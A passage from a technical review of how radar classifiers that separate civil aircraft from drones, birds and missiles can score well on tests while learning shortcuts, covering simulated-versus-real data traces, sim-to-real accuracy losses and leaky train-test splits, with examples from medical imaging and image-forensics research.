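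This procedure classified 2,609 tracks as drones and 749 as birds. Drones would then make up 78% of the tracks, which seems high for several days of recording, but nobody can calculate the accuracy without labels. Another problem is that the thesis defines mean heading as the average direction of travel, not the amount of turning, so drones that flew back and forth along one line could fall into the same groups because of their direction alone.

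Other studies have used similar mixtures. Tsakirakis describes work by Mohajerin and colleagues that combined real radar tracks of birds and aircraft with simulated drone tracks and reached 99% accuracy. *A Review of Security Incidents and Defence Techniques* (2022) notes that this work did not fully account for atmospheric and environmental effects. Real tracks contain such effects, so their absence from the simulated ones could itself identify the drones. By comparison, a study that used real radar tracks for both birds and drones reached about 85%. The birds, drones and radars all differed, so the 14-point gap is only a hint of what confounding might have contributed. (Measuring the loss properly requires testing the same classifier on both kinds of data.)

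### Shortcut learning

Researchers call this behaviour shortcut learning. The model finds a rule that works on its training and test data but has little to do with the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many machine-learning failures that seem separate are symptoms of this one problem. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes a general tendency behind it. When several features are sufficient for correct classification, neural networks tend to learn the easier ones, even if those features do not belong to the object.

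Shortcuts also occur when all the data are real. MSTAR is a widely used set of radar images of ten types of ground military vehicle. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that the background in these images correlates with the type of vehicle, and that networks overfit to it. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of each image to remove the vehicle and trained a network on the narrow frame that remained. The network still identified the type of the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

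Shaya also tested the effect of changing the background, using a newer dataset with 40 kinds of civilian vehicle. A network given only the background scored 75.6% on held-out images from the scenes used in training, but 6.9% in new scenes. With the whole image, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. Giving the network only the vehicle raised accuracy in new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had been lowering accuracy there.

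A more specialised model did not solve the problem. Shaya repeated the tests with a network that other researchers had already trained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicles blanked out, it was 4 to 6 points more accurate than the original network, which shows that it made greater use of the background. The ordinary score did not reveal this, because the two networks were almost equally accurate on whole images from familiar scenes. Air tracks have no ground scene behind them, so these figures do not apply to them, but a classifier could use noise and tracker settings in a similar way.

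### A documented case from medicine

Chest X-rays are a closer parallel, because researchers collected the two classes from different places. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained networks to recognise the disease in X-rays. Images from infected patients were scarce, so the teams took them from online collections and added images of uninfected patients from older hospital archives.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset whose positive and negative images came from different sources. The 408 positive images were mostly from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images were from one American hospital. Their network did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

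To find the cause, the team mapped the image areas that most influenced the network. The maps often highlighted the letters that radiographers use to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of these letters differed between the two sources. When the team swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, the network's estimates shifted towards the class the new letters came from. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

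DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler models lost just as much performance, so the network's size did not explain it. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so it was not due to patients whose X-rays looked normal. They concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the network's performance.

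Using similar sources did not remove the problem. The positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region and the same research group, but a network trained on them also did badly on images from elsewhere. For air tracks, this suggests that even a good simulator and careful matching may leave traces that a classifier can use to tell real tracks from simulated ones.

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested for such traces. They covered the centre of each X-ray with a black square, which hid most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify the dataset each image came from. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network ranks a random image from one dataset above a random image from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.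 The network scored at least 0.92 for every pair of datasets.

Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, found that testing on COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled from many sources, inflated results. A review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

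But mixed sources do not always leave the same traces. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that could detect only one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. These networks could separate infected from uninfected patients in COVIDx, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those datasets could still contain other shortcuts that this test would miss.

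### Which way the errors go

Source confounding can cause missed threats or false alarms, depending on which class's traces resemble those of the live radar.

Suppose every object, civil or hostile, flies straight and level at a constant speed. Its true acceleration is then zero and doesn't help identify its class. With the radar errors from the earlier example (50 m along each axis, one fix every 5 seconds), live tracks still show an apparent acceleration of about 4.9 m/s². ADS-B positions are much smoother. If their error from one fix to the next is 2 m, the apparent acceleration is only 0.2 m/s², while a simulated track without noise shows no acceleration.

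Suppose the classifier uses only this apparent acceleration and puts its threshold halfway between the two classes. It scores 100% on a random held-out test in all three cases below. The last column gives its results on 1,000 live radar tracks, of which 980 are civil and 20 are threats.

| Training data | Civil (m/s²) | Threat (m/s²) | Rule learned | Errors on live radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil tracks from radar, threats simulated without noise | 4.9 | 0 | Below about 2.5 is a threat | 20 missed threats |
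| Civil tracks from ADS-B, threats simulated with radar noise | 0.2 | 4.9 | Above about 2.5 is a threat | 980 false alarms |
| Civil tracks from ADS-B, threats simulated without noise | 0.2 | 0 | Below 0.1 is a threat | 20 missed threats |

In the first case, the classifier learns that noise is a sign of a civil flight. Every live track is noisy, so it labels all of them civil. In the second case, it learns that noise is a sign of a threat, so it labels all of them threats. Adding realistic noise to the simulation reversed the error because the developer left the civil tracks smooth. In the third case, neither class resembles live radar, and the labels depend on which side of the threshold the live tracks happen to fall.

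Operators would quickly notice 980 false alarms, but missed threats are harder to notice. The classifier in the first case never raises a false alarm, so operators would see no errors in its log until an attack.

A real classifier would combine the trace with other evidence, so the errors would be less extreme. Suppose an object's motion favours "threat" by 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If its noise favours "civil" by 20 to 1, and the two are independent, the combined odds are 5 to 1 for "civil" and the probability of a threat drops to 17%. With ADS-B civil tracks and noisy simulated threats, the trace favours "threat" instead. An ordinary airliner whose motion favours "civil" by 100 to 1 would still be classified as civil, but an unusual civil flight at 4 to 1 would become a false alarm.

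Researchers have measured errors in both directions in programs that detect AI-generated images. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined GenImage, a dataset that pairs real photographs with generated images. The photographs were JPEG files, which lose some detail in compression, while the generated images were uncompressed.

When the team compressed the generated images, the detectors classified many more of them as real, even at a high JPEG quality of 95. This resembles a simulated threat being classified as civil once radar noise is added to it. Compression might also have erased genuine signs of generation, so the team also tested real photographs that had never been compressed. One detector labelled only 80.5% of them as real, so almost a fifth were false alarms. Changing the file format removed most of these false alarms with light compression (94.8% labelled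 real) and all of them with heavy compression (100%).

A classifier can also assign nearly everything from an unfamiliar source to one class. In another experiment, Maguolo and Nanni trained a network to separate COVID-19 images from the rest with the lungs still hidden, then tested it on a dataset it had not seen. The network labelled nearly all the new images as COVID-19. They suggest that the COVID-19 collection, which came from doctors all over the world, had no distinctive style, so the network used it as the class for anything it did not recognise. A classifier that learns the style of one civil archive might likewise label a new radar's tracks as threats.

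### Telling real from simulated within one class

A developer can check for source traces by keeping the class fixed and changing only the source. For example, the developer could train a classifier to tell measured airliner tracks from airliner tracks simulated with the same software that produced the missile tracks. If the classifier can tell them apart, the data contain a trace that a threat classifier could also use.

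The simulated airliners should follow the same paths as the measured ones. Otherwise the classifier may separate them by route or manoeuvre, as may have happened with the pigeon. The check should also use the same features, data cleaning and type of model as the threat classifier, and the test flights should be separate from those used in training. With equal numbers from each source, guessing would be right about half the time. With 200 independent test tracks, chance can move the score about 7 points either way, so a score of 80% would be cause for concern but 54% would not.

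A high score shows that the data contains a trace of its source, but the threat classifier may not rely on that trace. The developer can check by giving the finished threat classifier measured and simulated versions of the same airliner flights. If it labels the measured versions civil and the simulated versions threats, it is responding to the source.

*AEROBLADE* (2024) describes an experiment like this on detectors of generated images. The researchers took two sets of generated images and pretended that one was real. The detectors received files recording how each image differed from a computer reconstruction of it, rather than the images themselves. When the researchers saved these files as JPEGs for the supposedly real set and left the others uncompressed, the detectors classified the first set as real because of the file format.

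Such a trace can also distort tests of robustness. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that one detector's AUC rose when the test images were heavily compressed. Saving all the images in the same format beforehand halved the increase, from 0.022 to 0.011. A radar developer who adds noise to test tracks could see a similarly misleading improvement if noise is already a sign of the correct class.

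Passing the check does not prove that the simulated threats are realistic, because a simulator that reproduces airliners well may still get a missile's turns or radar echo wrong. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) adjusted its simulated civil flights to match OpenSky data closely, but acknowledged that this did not validate the hostile ones. It also found that a trivial program using eight statistics could separate its simulated kinds of intent with up to 100% accuracy on full flights and about 90% on 30-second pieces. The kinds were probably easy to separate because the simulation made them so different.

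Simulating every class removes source confounding, but a classifier can still learn limits that the simulation imposes. In their all-simulated dataset, Bhutia and colleagues limited small civil aircraft to speeds of 75 to 105 m/s and air-to-air missiles to 200 to 500 m/s. A classifier could separate these two simulated classes perfectly with a single threshold at 150 m/s, whether or not real aircraft and missiles stay within those ranges.

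### When the difference is real

A high score does not have to come from a shortcut, because missiles and airliners really are different. A supersonic missile flies much faster than any airliner in service, and a classifier that uses its speed has learned a real difference between the two classes. Even if a source trace exists, the classifier may not depend on it.

There are also physical reasons to expect less obvious differences between birds and drones. In *Distinguishing Aerial Intruders from Trajectory Data*, Petrizze, Koorehdavoudi and colleagues (2021) modelled both as objects with inertia that correct their own motion while random forces disturb it. Their method separates the two using the autocorrelation of speed, which measures how closely the speed at one moment resembles the speed a little later. They tested it only on synthetic data, but the idea does not depend on a quirk of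 any simulator.

However, tracking software also changes the autocorrelation of speed, because the smoothing in a Kalman filter makes successive speeds more alike. If only one class has been filtered, the autocorrelation will reflect both the physical difference between the classes and the difference in their data sources. A developer cannot tell from the feature's importance how much each contributes.

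A classifier can also learn a real physical difference that is the wrong one for the task. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) points out that the pneumonia images in several studies came from children, while the average age of the COVID-19 patients was over 40. Children have smaller rib cages, so a network could separate the images by recognising children without learning to recognise pneumonia. Similarly, fighters in a training set may fly mainly over military ranges, and simulated drones may turn constantly because a script chose their waypoints. A classifier can use either pattern successfully until a fighter flies along an airway or a drone flies straight.

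How much this matters depends on the threat. A very fast missile is easy to separate from civil traffic by speed, so a trace of the data's source adds little. A fighter cruising at airliner speed, or a propeller-driven drone flying at the speed of a light aircraft, moves much more like civil traffic. For these objects, the classifier may reduce its training error most easily by using traces of the simulator.

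## How much is lost between simulated or logged data and real radar?

Researchers can measure the effect of training on simulated or logged data by training the same classifier twice, once on that data and once on real radar data, and testing both versions on the same real radar data. The difference between the two scores is the sim-to-real gap. Many papers instead compare a score on simulated test data with a score on real test data, which is less reliable because one test set may be harder than the other.

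### Motion

NASA engineers ran into this problem while testing a collision-avoidance system for small drones. The drone's radar often tracked things that were not aircraft, and the system took action to avoid them. The engineers wanted a classifier to sort the tracks, but two days of flying had given them little radar data to train it on.

Holbrook, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Aerial Object Trajectory Classification by Training on Flight Controller Data*, trained a classifier on flight-controller logs, in which an aircraft records its own position and velocity. They then tested it on radar tracks.

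| Class | Training: flight logs | Test: radar tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Light aircraft | 1 flight, 1.6 hours (Cessna 206H) | 21 tracks, 0.14 hours (Cessna 172) |
| Fixed-wing drones | 229 flights, 178 hours (three models) | 22 tracks, 0.13 hours (one model) |
| Multirotor drones | 192 flights, 24 hours (three models) | 16 tracks, 0.21 hours (one model) |

Holbrook and colleagues resampled the logs to match the radar's nine updates a second and computed 13 features from velocity. These were the average, maximum, minimum and variance of horizontal, vertical and total speed, plus the number of times the vertical velocity changed sign. An earlier NASA classifier, trained on radar, had also used radar cross-section (RCS). They had to drop RCS because flight logs contain no radar echo, so a classifier trained on logs can't learn from this kind of signal.

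The classifier labelled about 99% of its training data correctly, but only 79.7% of radar tracks when it used just the first second of each track. With the first four seconds, it labelled 88.9% correctly.

The fall from 99% to 79.7% overstates the effect of changing the data source, because the 99% was measured on the same logs used for training. Fixed-wing drones also make up 87% of the logged hours, so a classifier that labeled every log segment as a fixed-wing drone would score about 87%.

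The improvement at four seconds is also difficult to interpret, because some tracks had dropped out of the test by then. The recall figures imply that the classifier got 47 of 59 tracks right after one second and 48 of 54 after four, so errors fell from 12 to six. The five missing tracks were probably too short, and some of them may have been hard to classify.

The most surprising result is that the classifier correctly identified every light aircraft from the start of its track, although its training data included only one light-aircraft flight, by a Cessna. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that speed made this easy. If light aircraft fly much faster than small drones, the classifier needs only a speed boundary somewhere between the two, and one flight is enough to place it. That flight captures little of the variety among light aircraft, so a slow microlight would be a harder test.

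The 100% also comes from only 21 tracks, all from one Cessna on one day. Even if the tracks were independent, a classifier that recognised 87% of light aircraft would get all 21 right about 5% of the time.

A fault in the radar's tracking probably also helped recall for light aircraft, the fastest class. In *Classifying Aircraft using Velocity Data with Support Vector Machines*, a follow-up with the same three classes, Dihel, Dolph and colleagues found that estimated speeds were usually too high in the first seconds of a track. They believe the radar's Kalman filter starts with an overestimate and corrects it as more detections arrive. Making everything look faster can push drones into the light aircraft class but cannot lower that class's recall. Holbrook and colleagues' recall for light aircraft was 92.5% on one-second pieces taken from whole tracks, where this error matters less.

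Holbrook and colleagues compare their best score with 84.4% for the earlier classifier trained on radar. The comparison is not fair, because the earlier classifier's third class was "not an aircraft", while theirs was multirotor drones. Flight logs could not have supplied the earlier third class, because birds and ground clutter don't produce them, yet these were the tracks that had triggered the avoidance system. Air defence developers face a similar problem, since they are unlikely to get logs from an opponent's missiles.

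The follow-up study offers a better measure of the gap. Dihel and colleagues used only average speed, trained once on radar and once on logs, and tested both versions on radar. These are the results for a support vector machine, the type of classifier used in both studies, averaged over the three classes:

| Training data | First second of radar track | Any second of radar track |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 75.2% | 95.9% |
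| Flight logs | 71.6% | 95.6% |

Training on logs instead of radar lowered the score by 3.6 percentage points on the first second of a track and by almost nothing on later seconds. If anything, the radar-trained scores are too high, because the training data included other seconds from the test tracks.

The start of the track was a much bigger problem, lowering performance by more than 20 points with either training set. The radar-trained version had learned from later parts of the tracks, where speed estimates had settled. When tested on the first second, it labelled 56% of multirotor tracks as fixed-wing drones and 14% of fixed-wing tracks as light aircraft. Training on real radar data did not help when the data came from the wrong stage of the track. An air-defence tracker with a similar fault could briefly make a slow civil aircraft look like a faster threat just when an operator first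 sees it.

### A feature that worked only on logs

Dihel and colleagues also tried to measure how steadily each aircraft flew. They expected a light aircraft to hold its speed better than a small drone because it is heavier. For each second of data, they fitted a straight line to the speed readings, divided the deviations from the line by the fitted speed, and took the logarithm of the variance of these scaled deviations.

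On flight logs, this single feature classified 80.4% of one-second pieces correctly. On radar tracks, even after retraining on radar, it scored only 35% to 43% on pieces from anywhere in the track, depending on the type of classifier, when guessing would give 33%. A version without the division by speed scored 52% to 60%.

Dihel and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Filtering smooths out small changes in speed, and an imprecise sensor adds false ones. The multirotors also had different flight controllers from the other aircraft, so some of the difference between classes in the logs may have come from the equipment. The radar tracked every class with the same sensor, and most of the difference disappeared. If the equipment did contribute, this is source confounding in entirely real data.

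Sensor noise can hide differences in speed variance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a light aircraft's speed varies by 0.05 m/s around the fitted line and a drone's by 0.3 m/s. If the logger adds an error of 0.02 m/s, the drone's variance is about 31 times the aircraft's (0.0904 against 0.0029). If a radar adds an error of 1 m/s, the ratio drops to 1.09. A variance estimated from ten readings is uncertain by about 50%, so the classifier can no longer use it to tell the two apart. Average speed is far less sensitive to noise, because an error of 1 m/s hardly matters when one aircraft flies tens of metres per second faster than another.

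The NASA data cannot separate noise from differences in equipment, but fitting the same logger to all three kinds of aircraft would help. If the feature still worked on the new logs, the difference in steadiness would be real and the radar would be too noisy to measure it. If it failed, the equipment would be the more likely explanation.

This may also be why more features did not always help. On one-second pieces from anywhere in the track, average speed alone scored 95.6%, while Holbrook and colleagues' 13 features scored 87.7%. The extra features may not be the only cause, because the two studies selected their logs differently (the follow-up used 17 hours of fixed-wing flight instead of 178). On the first second of the track, the 13 features scored 79.7% and average speed alone scored 71.6%.

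Average speed works well here because the three kinds of aircraft fly at different speeds. Dihel and colleagues warn that it will be less effective when different kinds of aircraft fly at similar speeds. A fighter cruising among airliners would be one example.

### Radar cross-section

An aircraft's radar cross-section (RCS) is much harder to simulate than its average speed. The aircraft's echo is the sum of echoes from many parts, which reinforce or cancel one another depending on their distances from the radar.

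When two strong reflectors on an aircraft are 10 m apart and side by side as seen from the radar, their echoes add together. If the aircraft turns slightly, one reflector moves closer to the radar and the other moves away. At a wavelength of 10 cm, the echoes cancel once the round-trip paths differ by half a wavelength, or 5 cm. This takes a turn of only 0.05 / (2 × 10) = 0.0025 radians, or 0.14 degrees.

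An error in the shape model can also make the simulated echoes cancel where the real ones add. This happens if the model places one of the reflectors 2.5 cm too near the radar, which makes the round trip 5 cm too short. A wing that bends in flight could easily move that far. A simulation may therefore get the average RCS about right but the pattern of peaks and dips wrong. This should affect classifiers that depend on the detailed pattern more than those that use an average over many angles.

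Ardon, Simko and Novoselsky (2020), in *Aerial Radar Target Classification using Artificial Neural Networks*, measured the effect of angle errors in simulation. They built a database of the radar cross-section (RCS) of eight aerial targets, including four versions of the same aircraft, from every direction. For each observed track, their program works out the angle from which the radar saw the target and looks up the RCS sequence that each candidate would have produced. Because the angle is uncertain, it generates several possible sequences per candidate. It then trains a small neural network on these sequences and uses it to identify the observed one.

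Accuracy on 640 simulated flights fell quickly as the angle error grew:

| Typical angle error | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.3% |
| 0.1° | 87.5% |
| 0.3° | 82.7% |
| 0.5° | 80.1% |

At the largest error, the program misidentified 83 targets and labelled another 44 "unknown", which it could do when the match was poor or the track was too short. Half a degree is a small error in practice, since Brient and colleagues' estimates for ships and ground vehicles were typically off by a few degrees.

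The test left out errors in shape. Ardon and colleagues used the same database to produce both the observed echoes and the training examples, so the program's model of each target was always perfect. With a real aircraft, errors in the model would add to errors in the angle.

*The Design of the 1D CNN–GRU Network Based on the RCS* reports 99.5% accuracy for six classes of missile, also on simulated data. Two pairs of classes have the same shape and differ only in trajectory, so the network must use the trajectory's effect on the RCS to tell them apart. Each class also has a fixed flight distance, so the network may have learned to recognise a missile fired over 600 km and could fail if the same missile flew 400 km.

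Motyka and colleagues' study of two cruise missiles also used calculated values. None of these three accuracies comes from measured echoes, so a developer cannot use them to determine how much performance would drop with a real radar.

### Micro-Doppler

White, Jahangir and colleagues (2023) tested this loss directly for micro-Doppler, using real drones, in *Urban Bird-Drone Classification with Synthetic Micro-Doppler Spectrograms*. They recorded birds and three models of drone with two radars overlooking the centre of Birmingham, England. Two of the models were large, with blades about 20 cm long. The third, the DJI Mini 2, weighs 250 g and produces little or no visible micro-Doppler. The classifier was a neural network that worked on spectrograms, images of how the frequencies in an echo change over time, each covering about 5.6 seconds.

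The team first trained the network on about 7,300 real spectrograms, half of birds and half of drones. They then replaced the spectrograms of large drones with simulated ones, kept the real ones of birds and Minis, and trained the network again. The test set contained only real spectrograms both times, and no flight appeared in both training and testing.

White and colleagues' simulation was unusually faithful. They recorded the path and motor speeds of each real drone flight and fed them into the simulator, so each simulated flight copied a real one. They added the simulated echo to real background noise, which the same radar had recorded in the same places when no drone was flying, and adjusted the echo's strength to match the real recordings.

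They tried four versions of the simulation, which differed in how they treated the motors:

| Training data for large drones | Accuracy | Bird recall | Large-drone recall | Small-drone recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 89.7% | 90.5% | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Simulated: four rotors, detailed speed record | 86.6% | 93.0% | 85.4% | 67.3% |
| Simulated: four rotors, coarser speed record | 85.9% | 93.9% | 83.0% | 65.4% |
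| Simulated: one rotor, detailed speed record | 86.1% | 93.3% | 84.2% | 66.6% |
| Simulated: all rotors at one fixed speed | 84.4% | 94.5% | 78.3% | 64.8% |

With the best simulation, accuracy fell by only 3.1 points, but the share of large drones that the network missed rose from 6.0% to 14.6%. With fixed motor speeds, it rose to 21.7%. Bird recall improved at the same time, which offset much of the effect on overall accuracy.

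The errors shifted towards the harmless class, as expected when that class is real and much of the other is simulated. White and colleagues conclude that the network overfitted to the shape of the simulated signal and had trouble recognising the real one. Recall for the Mini also fell by 6 to 8.5 points, although its training examples had not changed. This would happen if the network had learned to treat some trait of the simulator as a sign of a drone, because a real Mini lacks that trait.

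The background noise could be one such trait. White and colleagues collected the real recordings over two years, but the background noise for the simulated drones all came from one period in March 2022. They mention this as a limitation but did not test whether the network used this difference.

Simulating one rotor instead of four made little difference as long as its speed varied realistically. Holding the speed constant did more harm, probably because real motors keep changing speed to steady the drone, which broadens and shifts the lines in the spectrogram.

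Even the best version of the simulation needed manual corrections. The simulator treats each blade as a thin wire, and it produced up to ten pairs of lines around the body's echo, where the real large drones typically showed three to five at short range. The thin-wire model works poorly when, as here, the blades are about as long as the radar's wavelength. White and colleagues weakened the extra lines until the simulation resembled the recordings. A developer with no recording of a hostile drone would not know how many lines to weaken or how fast the drone's motors turn. The 3.1-point loss is therefore closer to a best case than a typical one.

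Laboratory checks cannot fully replace recordings from real radar. *Simulation based approach to classification of airborne drones* (2020) describes a drone simulator whose output agreed with small-scale laboratory tests. That agreement supports the simulator's echo calculations, but a small laboratory test does not include wind, city clutter or a target several kilometres away.

Simulated data can still be better than very little real data. Rojhani, Passafiume and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Data Augmentation Applied to Deep Learning Networks*, used a 77 GHz car radar to classify drones by their number of motors. A network trained on simulated signatures reached 78.7%, compared with 66.2% for one trained on a small measured set that the team had enlarged by standard signal processing. The result doesn't show how simulated data would compare with a large set of measurements.

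### Micro-Doppler from people

Many experiments on simulated micro-Doppler use people, whose moving arms and legs shift the frequency of a radar echo much as rotor blades do. These experiments are weak evidence about aircraft, but they give an idea of how widely the gap between simulated and real data can vary.

*FMNet* (2021) tested a network on 61 measured spectrograms of six activities, such as sitting down or falling. The network scored 92.1% when trained on 243 measured examples and 56.8% when trained on the same number of simulated ones. Adding more simulated examples did not close the gap. The score was 58.2% with 170 and 58.3% with 304.

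The simulated signals seem to have fallen short because they left out the effects of the room. They had no background noise and no multipath, which is the extra signal that arrives after bouncing off walls and furniture. When the researchers used another network to clean up the measured spectrograms before classifying them, the simulation-trained classifier reached 93.7%. The simulated movements must therefore have been fairly realistic. But the cleaning network was trained on measured examples, so this approach still needed real data.

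Other simulations of people have transferred far better. *DNN Transfer Learning from Diversified Micro-Doppler for Motion Classification* (Seyfioglu, Erol and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2015 study that lost only 1% in accuracy by training on simulated signatures. In their own experiment, Seyfioglu and colleagues trained a network on 32,000 simulated examples and then on 474 measured ones. It reached 97% accuracy, compared with 86% for a smaller network trained on the measured examples alone.

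This benefit depends on having some measured examples of every class. Seyfioglu and colleagues had 50 to 123 recordings of each activity, but a developer of a missile classifier may have none of the class that matters most.

### Range profiles and radar images

For high-resolution range profiles, the nearest thing to a transfer test is Jurado-Lucena and colleagues' experiment, whose measured test set contained only airliners.

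A fuller comparison is available for images from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along the radar's path into a picture. These images depend on many of the same reflections as range profiles. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, trained networks only on simulated images of ten ground vehicles and tested them on measured images from the MSTAR dataset.

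Two simulators used the same computer models of the vehicles and the same materials. One searches each model for standard reflecting shapes, such as plates and corners, while the other traces rays as they bounce off the surface. Training on data from the first gave 80.6% accuracy and training on data from the second gave 86.4%, so the method of calculation alone made a difference of almost 6 points. Training on both sets together gave 87.9%. About a third of the remaining errors came from confusing two similar tanks, the T-62 and the T-72.

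Camus and colleagues deliberately used ordinary models from the internet and did not adjust them to fit the measured vehicles. Another team had reached almost 95% accuracy on a dataset whose makers had used detailed records of each vehicle to bring the simulation close to the measurements. The accuracy of those methods dropped to 66% under slightly less favourable conditions. An air force can measure its own aircraft and correct the simulation, but it can rarely do this for an opponent's missile. The result from Camus and colleagues is therefore more relevant to threats than a higher score from a corrected simulation would be.

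Some of the loss would occur with real training data too. In *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery*, Pulella, Sica and colleagues (2024) trained and tested on real satellite images of parked aircraft at five airports. They found that observation geometry affected generalisation more than aircraft shape did. Real examples may therefore be of limited use if they were recorded from different angles than those the classifier will encounter.

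Adding noise to a simulation is also unlikely to be enough. *CorteXforge* (2026), a study of radio communication signals, tested a network trained on simulated signals. The network's accuracy fell from 61.4% on simulated test data to 23.2% on real recordings. If noise had been the main cause, the network should have done better on the stronger signals, but its accuracy showed no clear improvement. The signals were transmissions, not radar echoes, and the comparison used two different test sets, so the size of the fall is weak evidence of how much accuracy an aircraft classifier would lose.

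### Which signals transfer best

Average speed has transferred best to real radar, though the tests differ too much in their classes and radars to rank the features exactly. It transfers well because it is defined the same way in a log, a simulation and a radar track, and a settled tracker measures it accurately. Finer features of motion depend much more on the sensor and its filters. Features taken from the echo also require a good model of the object and its surroundings.

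| Signal | Best available test on real radar | Effect of training on another source |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | Light aircraft and two kinds of drone | Accuracy down 0.3 to 3.6 points |
| Small variations in speed | Light aircraft and two kinds of drone | Worked on logs, nearly useless on radar |
| Micro-Doppler | Large drones, small drones and birds | Accuracy down 3.1 to 5.3 points; large-drone recall down 8.6 to 15.7 |
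| RCS | None among the studies above | Unknown |
| Range profiles | Airliners only | Unknown for telling civil aircraft from threats |

None of these tests includes radar measurements of a real missile. This may not matter much for a very fast missile, because a classifier that uses speed can tolerate some error in the simulation. Whether the missile flies at 600 or 700 m/s, it is still far faster than an airliner.

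A subsonic cruise missile is a harder case because it flies at about the speed of an airliner. The classifier would have to rely on other evidence, such as its height, manoeuvres, RCS or range profile. In a simulation, the missile's height and turns depend on the mission the programmer chose, and its echo depends on a shape model that the developer may be unable to check. An armed force with radar recordings of its own cruise missiles could measure the loss for those types, but the result might not apply to an opponent's missile with a different shape or flight path.

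## Why can a held-out score be high when the classifier has learned the wrong thing?

Developers usually pick their test examples at random from the same collection as the training examples. The score then estimates how well the classifier will do on more examples from that collection. It is a fair guide to performance on live tracks only if those tracks resemble the collection in every respect that the classifier uses, including the radar, the weather and the mix of aircraft. A threat classifier has to work on days, and perhaps at sites, that nobody has recorded yet.

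### Near copies

A random split can also put nearly identical examples in both the training and test sets. Developers often cut long radar tracks into short overlapping pieces to get more training examples. *LSTM-Transformer Hybrid Network for UAV-Bird Classification Using Radar Track Information* (Jiang, Qiao and colleagues) turned about 900 tracks of birds and drones into 30,013 training pieces this way. Each piece has 30 measurements, taken 2 seconds apart, and starts one measurement later than the piece before it, so neighbouring pieces share 29 measurements.

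If a developer moved a random 20% of such pieces to the test set, about 96% of them (1 − 0.2²) would have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A classifier could label them correctly by matching them to those neighbours. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by dividing the tracks between the training and test sets before cutting them up, and their network labelled 98.3% of 421 test pieces correctly. But the test tracks came from the same radar as the training tracks, so the score doesn't show how well the network would label tracks from another radar. *FG-DeformT*, a study of anomaly detection in aircraft data, likewise keeps all the pieces of one flight on the same side of the split, because they share the weather and the state of the aircraft.

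Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, worked out how far near copies can inflate a score. In Shulman's model, each piece x of a recording r is the sum of three parts:

x = m + n_r + e

Here m is the class average, n_r is an offset shared by every piece of the recording (background interference, for example), and e is random error. The two classes differ in only one of 20 features. The offset affects the other 19 and is unrelated to class, so it doesn't help classify a new recording. But each recording has only one label, so a classifier that recognises a recording from training by its offset can label every piece of it correctly.

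With few recordings and many features, such a rule is easy to find. If N is no larger than p, a flat boundary can almost always separate N points in p dimensions, whatever their labels. Shulman's main experiment had 16 recordings and 19 features with offsets, so a boundary that sorted the recordings perfectly almost certainly existed.

Shulman set the real difference between the classes so that no classifier could average more than about 65% on new recordings. These are the results for a random forest over ten simulated datasets:

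| Size of offset, relative to random error | Accuracy with random pieces held back | Accuracy with whole recordings held back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.8% | 61.7% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 49.7% |

As the offsets grew, the score on the random test became nearly perfect, while accuracy on new recordings fell to chance. The classifier had learned to recognise recordings instead of using the one informative feature. This can happen without source confounding, even when the same equipment recorded both classes.

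Shulman found a similar drop in real recordings of the radio signals between two drone models and their controllers. The F1 score fell from 0.74 with random pieces of the recordings held out for testing to 0.46, about the level of guessing, with whole recordings held out. There were only four recordings of each drone model, and the signals were transmissions, not radar echoes.

### Three recording days over Gothenburg

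Raudberget and Sandberg (2020) found the same problem in radar echoes from airliners. In their master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology and Saab, *On Data-Driven Filter Development in Airborne Radar Systems*, they trained a network to identify aircraft types with one of Saab's airborne surveillance radars. The radar recorded aircraft, mostly commercial jets, over the Gothenburg region from a test facility on the ground.

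The network's input was a range-Doppler map, an image of echo strength at each distance and Doppler frequency. To make one, the radar sends a series of pulses and samples the echo at fixed delays after each pulse. Each delay corresponds to a short interval of distance, called a range bin. A Fourier transform across the pulses then separates the echo in each bin by frequency. The maps had 128 frequency channels and 21 range bins, with the aircraft in the middle bin. At about 100 m per bin, a typical figure for airborne radar, a map covers about 2 km, so most of it is background.

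Raudberget and Sandberg labelled the maps automatically by matching the radar's tracks to transponder data from air traffic control. They collected 120,700 maps on three days in 2020: 10,600 on 21 February, 64,036 on 12 March and 46,064 on 19 March. They had planned more recording days, but the Covid-19 pandemic cut air traffic. The maps fell into 19 classes: 18 aircraft types and "no target".

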